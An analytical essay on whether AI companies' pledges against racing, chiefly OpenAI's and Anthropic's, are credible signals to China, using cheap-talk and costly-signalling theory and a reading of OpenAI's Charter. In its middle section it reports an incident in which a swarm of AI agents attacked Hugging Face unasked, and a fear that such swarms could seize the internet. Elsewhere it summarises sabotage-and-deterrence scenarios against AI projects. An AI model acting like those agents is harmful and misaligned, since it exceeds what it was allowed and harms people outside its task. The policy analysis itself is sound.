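# AI companies' pledges against racing as signals to foreign governments

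## What have AI companies promised about racing, and why might a foreign government listen?

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence have promised, in some form, not to race. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, did so in 2018, when it was a non-profit research laboratory. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, both called for slower progress.

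Companies make these promises mostly with staff, customers, regulators and the press at home in mind. Foreign governments read them too, and the Chinese government has the most reason to. It has to decide whether to change its own plans because a private company, under another government's laws, says it will hold back. If the company means it and can keep its promise, China could take more time over safety or use the interval to catch up. If the company doesn't hold back, relaxing would leave China further behind in a technology it has made a national priority.

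Most of the promises concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, uses a looser definition, AI "generally smarter than humans", which is harder to test. The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* noted in April 2026 that the definition had blurred over time. This blurring is a problem for anyone relying on a promise that takes effect only when AGI is near.

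A frontier company is one that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Race dynamics arise when several such companies would prefer to be careful, but each fears that another will get there first. One cuts its testing to keep up, the others see it moving faster and cut theirs, and all end up less cautious than any of them wanted. OpenAI worried in its Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Races between states work in much the same way, with national security as the motive instead of revenue.

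Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems, raises the stakes of such a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates where this could lead. Suppose a company has one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A lead of a few months at the start of that year could become a very large lead by the end.

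A foreign government has to plan without knowing whether the acceleration has begun, because this is disputed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found mixed evidence. Anthropic's own measurements showed a new, higher trend, but independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

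### Four kinds of promise

The promises fall roughly into four kinds.

1. Stepping aside for another project. OpenAI undertook in its Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.
2. Pausing if safeguards are missing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as described in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, requires additional safeguards when models reach set thresholds of capability and risk, which implies waiting if the safeguards are not ready.
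3. Slowing to an agreed pace. Amodei's September 2026 essay is the main example: companies would limit how fast capabilities improve so that safety work could keep up, with outside evaluators inside each company to check.
4. Deploring the race. In November 2025 OpenAI called on frontier laboratories to agree on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics", as Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, reported.

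Some of these statements are easier for outsiders to check than others. A promise to step aside or pause has a trigger, so in principle someone could notice if the trigger occurred and the company carried on. When a company calls for "mechanisms", it makes no commitment that anyone could later show it had broken.

Pacing is the vaguest pledge, because no one has specified a pace. Altman has said that it does not mean stopping and that progress will continue to be rapid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to pace automated AI research. IFP called the letter's use of the term vague and proposed that pacing mean identifying the research activities that pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and moving people and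 computing power to other work once a company crosses a threshold. IFP notes that capabilities might still improve much faster under this definition than they do today. A foreign ministry that took pacing to mean "slow down" and expected American progress to level off could therefore see it accelerate even if every company kept its pledge.

It is also unclear what a company would hold back. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, endorsed Amodei's call but added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from public release. Withholding release might protect the public from a dangerous product, but it would do little for a rival government, which has at least as much to fear from a model that only its American developers can use and that the government can't buy and examine.

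Statements against racing also tend to be about races between companies. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI said it opposed "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. In the original post, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI credits commercial competition with driving progress and describes countries as having a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A reader in Beijing would find no offer in the post to stop competing with China.

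### Why a rival would care

A foreign government might listen mainly because a few companies largely set the pace of AI progress, which makes their intentions worth knowing. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind the American frontier, and says Chinese labs are constrained partly by a shortage of computing power, which US export controls on advanced chips have made worse. The commentator Alberto goes further in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, arguing that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them.

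Many people in Washington also describe the contest as winner-take-all. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* discusses the belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first reaches something like AGI will use it for strategic gain and win outright. Even if that belief is wrong, a Chinese official who knows that Americans hold it has reason to be alarmed by an American lead, whatever he thinks of AGI himself.

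If the leader kept a promise to slow down, the country behind could catch up sooner. Suppose that a follower is six months behind a leader and both advance at the same speed. If the leader drops to half speed and the follower doesn't, the follower draws level in twelve months. If the leader stops, it takes six. In general, a lead of $L$ months lasts for $L/(1-s)$ months when the leader slows to a fraction $s$ of its former speed. (This ignores copying and theft, which would shorten the time, and chip shortages, which would lengthen it.) Amodei hopes that slowing down might give safety research another year or two. That is longer than the lead Brookings describes, if "several months" is more accurate than "or more", so a complete American halt would use up the lead before the safety work was finished. This is presumably why he combines pacing with restrictions on chips for China, which slow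 the follower as well.

A government that fears being overtaken and doesn't believe the leader will slow down can spend more and regulate less, steal the leader's models, or try to stop the leader. The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* is about the last option. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI and later that year joined Meta to run its superintelligence laboratory. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

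Hendrycks and his co-authors think that the AI powers are already in a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, a state that sees a rival come close to superintelligence acts early, because the rival may either lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and gain weapons or economic strength that leave other states at its mercy. The state begins with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, such as bribing an insider to tamper with training data or having hackers quietly spoil a training run. It can escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling or power supplies and, in the extreme, to missile strikes on data centres. Each side knows that the other can do this, so neither makes an open bid for dominance.

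*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the race, because militaries want the same hazardous capabilities that are supposed to trigger a pause, and because neither side can check that the other has stopped. Yet its argument also gives a rival a reason to care what the companies intend. It recommends that states distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only run consumer services, and that they use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. A credible pledge would help a rival make that distinction.

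The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* rests on nuclear history (in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme) and on the physical exposure of data centres, so it is better evidence of what a frightened state could do than of what Beijing plans. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a partly sympathetic reply, treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, but says it would probably slow the most advanced projects for a while rather than halt them for good, and would risk military escalation. If companies learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. If that is right, a rival that doubts a pledge has no low-risk way to protect itself by sabotage, and both governments would gain a good deal from a true pledge that the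 other side could recognise as true.

### Three things a listener might believe

An official who reads one of these pledges might conclude that the technology is dangerous, that the company intends to hold back, or that the company's country will hold back. Each conclusion needs different evidence and would justify a different change of plan, though the three are easy to confuse.

Amodei's main evidence of the danger was an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one had asked them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. An official in Beijing can study the incident without trusting Amodei, and may worry about Chinese systems doing the same. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, saw this as an opportunity and urged the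 US and Chinese governments to use their September 2026 talks to share their concerns about losing control of AI models.

Fear of AI doesn't reliably produce caution. A military might want a system capable of seizing the internet, even if the system could do so by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. So a government that fully believed the warnings could respond by funding safety research, speeding up its own programme, or both.

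The company's intentions are harder to judge, because it has usually also made statements that favour competing. OpenAI promised in its Charter to step aside, but said in the same document that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Anthropic argued in a 2026 paper on US–China competition that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. He may well be sincere on both counts, but to Beijing the combination looks like an offer to show restraint towards American competitors and not towards China. It won't help that the biggest technology companies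 have themselves promoted the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts.

Even a sincere promise from a company can reveal very little about what the United States will do. If one company slows down alone, its competitors can hire its engineers and take its customers, and American progress continues. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing down on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". Altman concedes that international coordination is the clearest case in which his company would need government support. The companies' own proposals also protect the national lead. Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not allow Beijing to overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3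 steps to pace AI development*. IFP likewise wants Washington to extend the lead to gain time for managing the risks. These positions make it less surprising that Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

How much a company's restraint slows its country depends on how many companies are at the frontier. If there were twenty, one of them slowing down would make little difference. If Alberto is right that there are really two, and both slowed down, the United States would slow down for a time whatever its president wanted, unless another company caught up or the government found a way to make them continue.

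## When does a promise tell a rival anything?

A promise to hold back is informative only if a company that didn't mean it would have been less likely to make it. If every company would make the same promise whatever it intended, hearing it should not change what an official in Beijing believes. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly with diplomats and generals in mind, and much of what they found applies to AI companies.

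### Cheap talk

A signal is a statement or act that an observer uses to judge the sender's intentions. Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make just as easily without meaning it. A chief executive's essay favouring slower progress is largely cheap talk on the day he publishes it, because he can go on hiring engineers, buying chips and training models as before.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave economists their basic model of cheap talk, meaning statements that are neither binding nor verifiable. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, such as how dangerous a technology is on a scale from 0 to 1. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. If their interests differ somewhat, then in equilibrium (where neither can do better by changing strategy alone) the sender reveals only which band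 of the scale the figure falls in. The receiver might learn that the danger is "high" but not that it is 0.7. The closer their interests, the more precise the communication can be, as Trager (2024) notes in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*.

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Cheap Talk* cover two extreme cases. A sender who wants exactly what the receiver wants can reveal everything. If one side's gain is the other's loss, talk conveys nothing useful. Game theorists call this babbling. The receiver ignores the message, and the sender, knowing this, has no reason to choose it carefully.

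A pledge not to race has some of the features of babbling, because a company that intends to race and one that intends to hold back have the same reasons to make it. Both would like China to relax, the racer because winning would then be easier and the cautious company because its own caution would then be safer. Both also want to please regulators and staff. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises this problem about companies' ethical commitments in general, and allows that such documents may be useless for predicting how a company will behave.

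Reputation can give cheap talk some value. Trager cites work by the political scientist Anne Sartori on how states' threats are more credible because states need to keep a reputation in bargaining. A company that expects to make more promises likewise has a reason to keep this one. But this reasoning depends on repeated dealings, and a promise about AGI may have to be kept only once, when a company that breaks it no longer much needs a good reputation.

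### The security dilemma and reassurance

Honest parties also suffer when nobody can believe a promise. Suppose two states want only to be safe. Each arms because it can't be sure of the other's intentions, each takes the other's arming as a sign of hostility, and they end up in a conflict that neither wanted. This is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis helped make central to the study of international relations.

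*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) describes two kinds of state that a rival may be facing. A state with "stag hunt" preferences would rather cooperate if the other side does too, while one with "prisoners' dilemma" preferences would rather take advantage of a rival that cooperates. In AI, the first kind of United States would most prefer that both countries slow down, and the second would most prefer that only China did. China may not be able to tell which kind it faces, and slowing down alone is its worst outcome in either case.

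Reassurance means persuading a rival that one does not intend to exploit it. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist whom Yoder quotes, distinguishes it from bargaining, in which states already know that their interests conflict. States reassure each other to avoid such a conflict. Yoder adds that a state has reason to reassure a rival only if their goals are not wildly at odds, the rival is unsure of the state's goals, and the rival might otherwise protect itself in ways that hurt the state. China could protect itself in such ways by building AI faster, or by the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

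Yoder's main conclusion is that reassuring a rival is harder than making a credible threat. A state whose power is growing has good reason to behave well while others can still punish it, so its good behaviour today is weak evidence of what it will do once they can't. This applies with some force to AI, because an American company on its way to AGI, or a government that controls such a company, is about as extreme a case of growing power as a rival could imagine.

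Reassuring gestures also tend to hurt those who make them sincerely. A government that is really willing to fight loses little by committing to it, but a sincere company that slows down may lose customers and its lead. Some sincere companies will therefore stay quiet, which makes them harder to tell from insincere ones.

Finally, the observer may not know why a company made a gesture. A company might delay a model because it worries about a race with China, because its lawyers fear liability, or because hackers could steal the model. Only the first reason helps much in predicting how the company will behave towards China, and an insincere company would gladly let Beijing assume that was the reason.

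### Four kinds of cost

The usual answer to these problems is a costly signal, a statement or act that an insincere sender would lose too much by imitating, though a sincere sender may lose little by it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* mentions the gazelle that leaps high when a predator approaches. The leap takes energy, but it draws on speed and agility that a healthy gazelle needs anyway to escape. An AI company that builds an expensive safety-testing laboratory may be in a similar position if it would have wanted the laboratory in any case. A company that plans to skip the tests would be paying for something it has no use for.

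In the 1950s, the United States was trying to convince its adversaries that it would go to war over distant interests. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state makes such a commitment more credible by tying its own hands, so that backing down becomes impossible or painful (summarised in Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a signal credible. A leader ties his hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish him for breaking, a punishment political scientists call audience costs. He sinks costs by spending money at the outset, for instance on mobilising troops, that he can't recover whatever happens next. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and those who send one go on to act if a rival challenges them. This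 result depends on the costs being large enough to deter bluffers, and in practice an observer often can't tell whether they are.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Varying these separately gives two more kinds of cost. Installment costs come later, whatever the sender does. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory to show that it will defend the ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Reducible costs are incurred immediately, but the sender can recover some of them by keeping its word.

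Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | An example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
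| Sunk costs | Now | No | Heavy investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification, or accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

The examples don't fit the categories neatly. A company that commits to years of outside verification might cancel the contract in the second year. Quek recognises this problem with some installment costs and suggests that a sender may also have to tie its hands so that it can't stop paying.

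Some experimental evidence suggests that a signal's cost affects whether people believe it. Quek found that sunk, installment and hand-tying signals were no more credible than free ones when the cost was low, but far more credible when it was high. Reducible costs were the only kind that made signals more credible even when they were small. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, in which both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved the politicians thought a foreign leader was. How credible they found a given signal varied a good deal with their general outlook on foreign policy, so two officials in Beijing might reasonably read the same pledge differently.

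This research is mainly about resolve, meaning whether a state will fight. Yoder's argument suggests that promises of restraint should be harder to believe. If Quek's pattern still applies to restraint, small gestures such as a modest grant for safety research would gain a company almost no credibility in Beijing.

The costs that make a promise credible may need to be enormous when the prize is AGI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about how a country would use AI rather than how fast it would develop it, but the difficulties are similar. An aggressive government that expected to gain a decisive advantage could accept almost any cost until then and break its word afterward. Even a very large fine might seem trivial if AI made the economy many times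 bigger. Intentions can also change when new people take over, or when the same people gain more power and want different things. A company is just as exposed to this, since its board can replace a chief executive who made a promise in good faith.

Patell and Guest also doubt that audience costs would make such promises much more credible. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. American customers seem no more likely to abandon a company for breaking a promise that would have helped China.

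Restraint may be possible, because a rival government may doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage, or may expect to catch up later. Such a government needs much less reassurance, and for a shorter time, than one convinced that its survival is at stake.

### OpenAI's system card and Anthropic's delay

*Decoding Intentions* includes a case study of how companies release large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It compares Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot, Claude, with OpenAI's decision to publish a system card alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, a document describing the model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them.

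Researchers interested in GPT-4's risks welcomed its system card, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged it less effective as a signal of OpenAI's general commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as an inconspicuous "research preview" of a model that some customers were already using. Its success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to speed up its internal review of products. OpenAI had not intended the release as a signal about racing, but outsiders learned more from it about the company's attitude to racing than from the system card, which was meant to show caution.

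Anthropic, by contrast, held Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product. The study classified the lost revenue as an installment cost and concluded that the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

The comparison fits the theory, but it would give a foreign government only limited reassurance. Outsiders can't see how much revenue a company has forgone or be sure why it waited. And a company that gives up some early sales of a chatbot has not shown that it would give up AGI, where the temptation to race would be far greater. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. An official used to judging resolve by troop movements might not count a start-up's delayed product as a sacrifice.

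The study had consequences for Toner, one of its authors, who was on OpenAI's board when it appeared. She claimed in a 2024 interview that Altman had responded by lying to other directors to try to push her out (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The board was already discussing whether to dismiss Altman. It fired him in November 2023, but he soon returned. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. Altman had complained to colleagues that any criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. He was right in signalling terms, because people tend to believe criticism of a company when it comes from someone who has reason to protect it.

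### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much difference cost makes. All the numbers here are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Suppose that a Chinese official thinks there is a 30% chance that an American company is sincere, meaning that it really intends to hold back. He also thinks that 90% of sincere companies would make an anti-racing pledge. The pledge costs little, so 80% of insincere companies would make it too. After hearing it, he should put the chance of sincerity at

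$$\frac{0.30\times0.9}{0.30\times0.9+0.70\times0.8}=\frac{0.27}{0.83}\approx0.33.$$

Out of 100 such companies, 30 would be sincere. Of those, 27 would make the pledge, and so would 56 of the 70 that aren't sincere. So 27 of the 83 companies that pledge would be sincere, or about 33%, and seeing a company pledge should raise the official's estimate that it is sincere only slightly, from 30%.

Now suppose that the pledge is costly enough that only 20% of insincere companies make it. Then 27 of 41 pledges are sincere:

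$$\frac{0.30\times0.9}{0.30\times0.9+0.70\times0.2}=\frac{0.27}{0.41}\approx0.66.$$

His belief has more than doubled because the rate at which insincere companies make the same promise has changed, even though sincere companies behave exactly as they did before.

The example also shows why companies might join a pledge that nobody finds very convincing. When the pledge is easy to make, 17 of the 100 companies stay silent, and only 3 of those are sincere. Silence therefore lowers the official's estimate that a company is sincere from 30% to about 18%, while making the pledge raises it by only 3 points.

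As Yoder's point about costs to honest senders implies, the costly pledge would be a weaker signal if it also deterred sincere companies. If only 40% of them made it, the official's estimate after a pledge would be 46% instead of 66%.

Contradictory messages would also weaken the pledge as a signal. CSET notes that signals from one sender may reinforce or undercut each other. In its 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic urged the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier AI. Suppose the official thinks an insincere company is twice as likely as a sincere one to publish such advice. After reading it, he would lower his estimate that the company is sincere from 66%, where it stood after the costly pledge, to about 49%. He might be misjudging Anthropic, which also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but he has to judge it by everything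 it publishes.

### From the company to the country

Even a sincere company will slow American progress only if it keeps its word under commercial pressure, its government lets it, and no other American company fills the gap. Suppose the chances of these are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. These numbers are again illustrative, but there are reasons to think none of them should be close to 1.

People with inside experience are fairly pessimistic about companies' ability to resist commercial pressure. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, wrote in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". But when OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Toner called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She said that pacing meant companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable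 safety standards. Axios cautioned that the market will partly determine how long such efforts last. A figure of 0.6 means that a sincere company is somewhat more likely than not to resist this pressure.

The second figure, 0.5, allows for a government that might press a company to carry on even if the company is willing to keep its promise. Beijing may doubt that an American company has much independence. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go. These military researchers repeatedly treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. Someone who thinks this way would give little weight to a company's promise unless Washington had endorsed it. CSET also argues that messages from companies and their government are more credible when they match.

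The 0.4 for competitors assumes that only a few companies are at the frontier.

Multiplying everything gives

$$0.33\times0.6\times0.5\times0.4\approx0.04$$

after the cheap pledge, and

$$0.66\times0.6\times0.5\times0.4\approx0.08$$

after the costly one. The costly pledge doubles the figure and still leaves it very low. If the official were completely certain that the company was sincere, he would reach only 12%. Beyond a certain point, then, a company can't do much for its country's credibility by proving its own good faith, and would do better to work on the other three factors.

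Each factor is conditional on those before it, so 0.4 is the chance that no American competitor fills the gap if the company is sincere, keeps its word and has its government's permission. If the government gave that permission because it feared AI, it might well restrain the other companies too, which would make this last factor higher. More importantly, the calculation leaves out other routes to American restraint. A shortage of chips, a financial crash, a serious accident or a treaty could slow every company, including the insincere ones. The 4% and 8% are therefore only the chance that the United States will hold back because of this particular pledge.

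Whether such a small chance matters depends on what the official is deciding. Let $p$ be the chance that America holds back, $G$ what China gains by slowing down if America does too, and $C$ what China loses by slowing down alone. Slowing down is worthwhile if $pG>(1-p)C$. If America would hold back only because of the pledge, the gain would have to be about 24 times the loss after the pledge that gives up little ($p=4\%$), and about 12 times after the one that gives up more ($p=8\%$). Few governments would accept those odds for a national AI programme. But an official who is only deciding whether to send a delegation to talk to the company risks very little, so an 8% chance might be enough.

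### Rivals with a common fear

Cheap talk may be more informative than the argument so far implies. Neither China nor the United States wants to lose control of AI, so their interests partly overlap, and Crawford and Sobel's model implies that cheap talk can then convey some information.

In a small version of the model, the true danger of losing control lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An American company knows the danger, but Beijing doesn't. Beijing wants its level of caution to match the danger. The company wants Beijing's caution to be 0.1 higher than that, because Chinese caution also protects the company's lead. Each side is worse off the further Beijing's caution is from the level that side prefers, whether too high or too low.

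In these conditions the company can't credibly report an exact figure, because it would be tempted to exaggerate. But it can credibly say whether the danger is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). Beijing would respond to "low" with caution of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the company wants caution of 0.4, which is halfway between those responses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Below 0.3 it does better by saying "low", and above 0.3 by saying "high". Beijing therefore learns which range the danger is in, even though the company gives up nothing by making the statement.

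If the company wanted Beijing's caution to exceed the danger by 0.25 or more, it would say "high" however large the danger was, and Beijing would learn nothing. So a warning is informative only if the listener thinks the speaker has little to gain by exaggerating. That is harder to believe of a company that calls for a long American lead over China.

This result does not extend from warnings to pledges, however. A warning is about a danger that threatens both countries, whereas a pledge is about what the company itself will do, and an insincere company gains when a rival believes it. If both governments already prefer a joint slowdown, talk alone can help them agree on when to start and what counts as a breach, but a government that planned to cheat would take part in the same talks.

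Another advantage of warnings is that the listener can sometimes check them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* observes that the content of some signals makes them harder to fake. If an American company publishes a test that makes AI agents misbehave, Chinese researchers can run it on their own models, so they don't have to trust the company, even if it gave up very little by publishing. If their models misbehave too, the Chinese government has a reason to be more careful at home, though it still won't know whether anyone in America will slow down.

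## What did OpenAI's promise to stop competing commit it to?

The stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter is unusual among anti-racing pledges because it suggests roughly when the company would have to act. In the Charter, published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" but says that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

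This sounds fairly firm, but OpenAI kept for itself nearly every judgement on which the promise depends.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

AI researchers usually call an AI system aligned when it pursues the goals they intend. OpenAI applied "value-aligned" to a whole project, so it presumably meant an organisation that shared its aim of making AGI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI's board would have to decide whether a competitor qualified, and might consider who owns the competitor, whom it answers to and how it proposes to share the benefits. A board that wanted to keep racing could easily object to the competitor's investors, military contracts or government.

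"Safety-conscious" is easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company publishes test results and whether it has ever delayed a release. But OpenAI set no minimum standard, and it didn't say whether the other project had to be more careful than OpenAI. If the two are equally careful, the only safety reason for OpenAI to step aside is that one careful company working alone is less dangerous than two racing each other.

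Nobody is well placed to judge whether a project "comes close to building AGI before we do", because that requires comparing the project with OpenAI. OpenAI knows its own unreleased models but not a competitor's, and outsiders know neither. In November 2026 OpenAI said it would publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. If competitors did the same, outsiders could roughly rank the leading companies, but they still couldn't tell from perplexity scores whether any company was about to build AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

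The trigger is ambiguous too. "Success in the next two years" could mean that the competitor reaches AGI at all in that time, or that it gets there first. Suppose OpenAI gives itself a 40% chance of reaching AGI first within two years, gives Anthropic 35%, and thinks there is a 25% chance that nobody will manage it. AGI is then very likely, but Anthropic doesn't have a better-than-even chance of being first, so OpenAI could carry on. Anthropic's chance of getting there at all might still be 60%, if there is a further 25% chance that it follows OpenAI within the two years. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

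The words "before we do" suggest that the competitor has to be ahead. If so, the clause is least likely to apply when several companies are near AGI and none has a clear lead. That is also when each company is most tempted to cut its testing.

OpenAI said only that better-than-even odds "might" be a "typical" trigger, so it could stop when a competitor's chances were 30%, or keep competing when they were 70%, without clearly breaking its word. It didn't say who would estimate the odds, and it didn't promise to publish the estimate.

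The promise also leaves unclear what OpenAI would give up. "Stop competing" could mean ending its largest training runs while still selling ChatGPT, or leaving the business altogether. "Start assisting" could mean lending a few safety researchers, or handing over its chips, staff and models. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI described the clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them", which sounds more like lending researchers than a merger.

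Finally, "case-by-case agreements" would require the other project's consent. It might refuse help, perhaps because it feared that OpenAI's staff would learn its secrets. The two would also have to negotiate at a time when OpenAI thought AGI was probably less than two years away. And the promise would be hard to enforce as a contract, because OpenAI made it to no company in particular and courts are generally reluctant to enforce a promise to agree on terms later.

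### Racing until the last two years

In the Charter's next section, "Technical leadership", OpenAI says it has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

The two commitments are compatible if they apply at different times. OpenAI could compete for years, then contribute what it had learned when a suitable project was close to AGI. A laboratory that had fallen far behind would have little to offer the leader. The Charter says OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others" to build beneficial AGI. *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's protest against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the goal was not for OpenAI to be the one to build AGI.

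The clause lets OpenAI race as hard as it likes until someone else is close to building AGI. By then OpenAI will have hired thousands of people, signed contracts for chips and taken investors' money, all of which make stopping harder. Its efforts to stay at the cutting edge may also have sped up its competitors. Stopping that late would still be much better than not stopping, since the last stage of a race is probably the most dangerous.

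### A promise that became more expensive

When OpenAI published the Charter, it was a non-profit with no shareholders, so stepping aside would have disappointed its staff and donors but would not have deprived investors of a return. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft initially invested $1 billion. By 2024 Microsoft's investment had passed $13 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. Microsoft's share of profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment. In 2023 OpenAI described the cap on returns and the stop-and-assist clause as two features of its structure meant to keep its incentives in line with a good outcome.

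OpenAI gave up almost nothing when it promised to stop competing, and the investors who arrived later gave it a reason to break the promise. The promise therefore did not necessarily become more credible as it became more expensive to keep. If OpenAI had repeated it once investors had billions at stake, it would have been telling them that it might one day help a competitor. That would have been a real risk, and a foreign government could have learned more from it than from the original promise.

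OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger, which didn't happen. A merger would have ended the competition between the two companies, as the clause envisages. But the board had other reasons to look for a partner after dismissing its chief executive. The approach doesn't show that the directors thought Anthropic was within two years of AGI, or that they had the Charter in mind.

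The clause is easy to confuse with OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft, which also depended on AGI. For years, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI had a financial reason to announce AGI and Microsoft had one to dispute the announcement. Willison noted that this term appeared to end on 27 April 2026. That change did not alter the Charter.

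### What the attorneys general secured

Before 2025 the Charter had some legal weight inside OpenAI. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* points out that the for-profit subsidiary's operating agreement put the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". A director who wanted to invoke the stop-and-assist clause could have cited that agreement to investors who objected.

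OpenAI then needed more money, and in late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the funding into debt unless it became a more conventional business, without caps on profits. In December 2024 it proposed to create an ordinary public benefit corporation, a business that must consider interests besides its shareholders'. A separate non-profit would do philanthropic work with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*.

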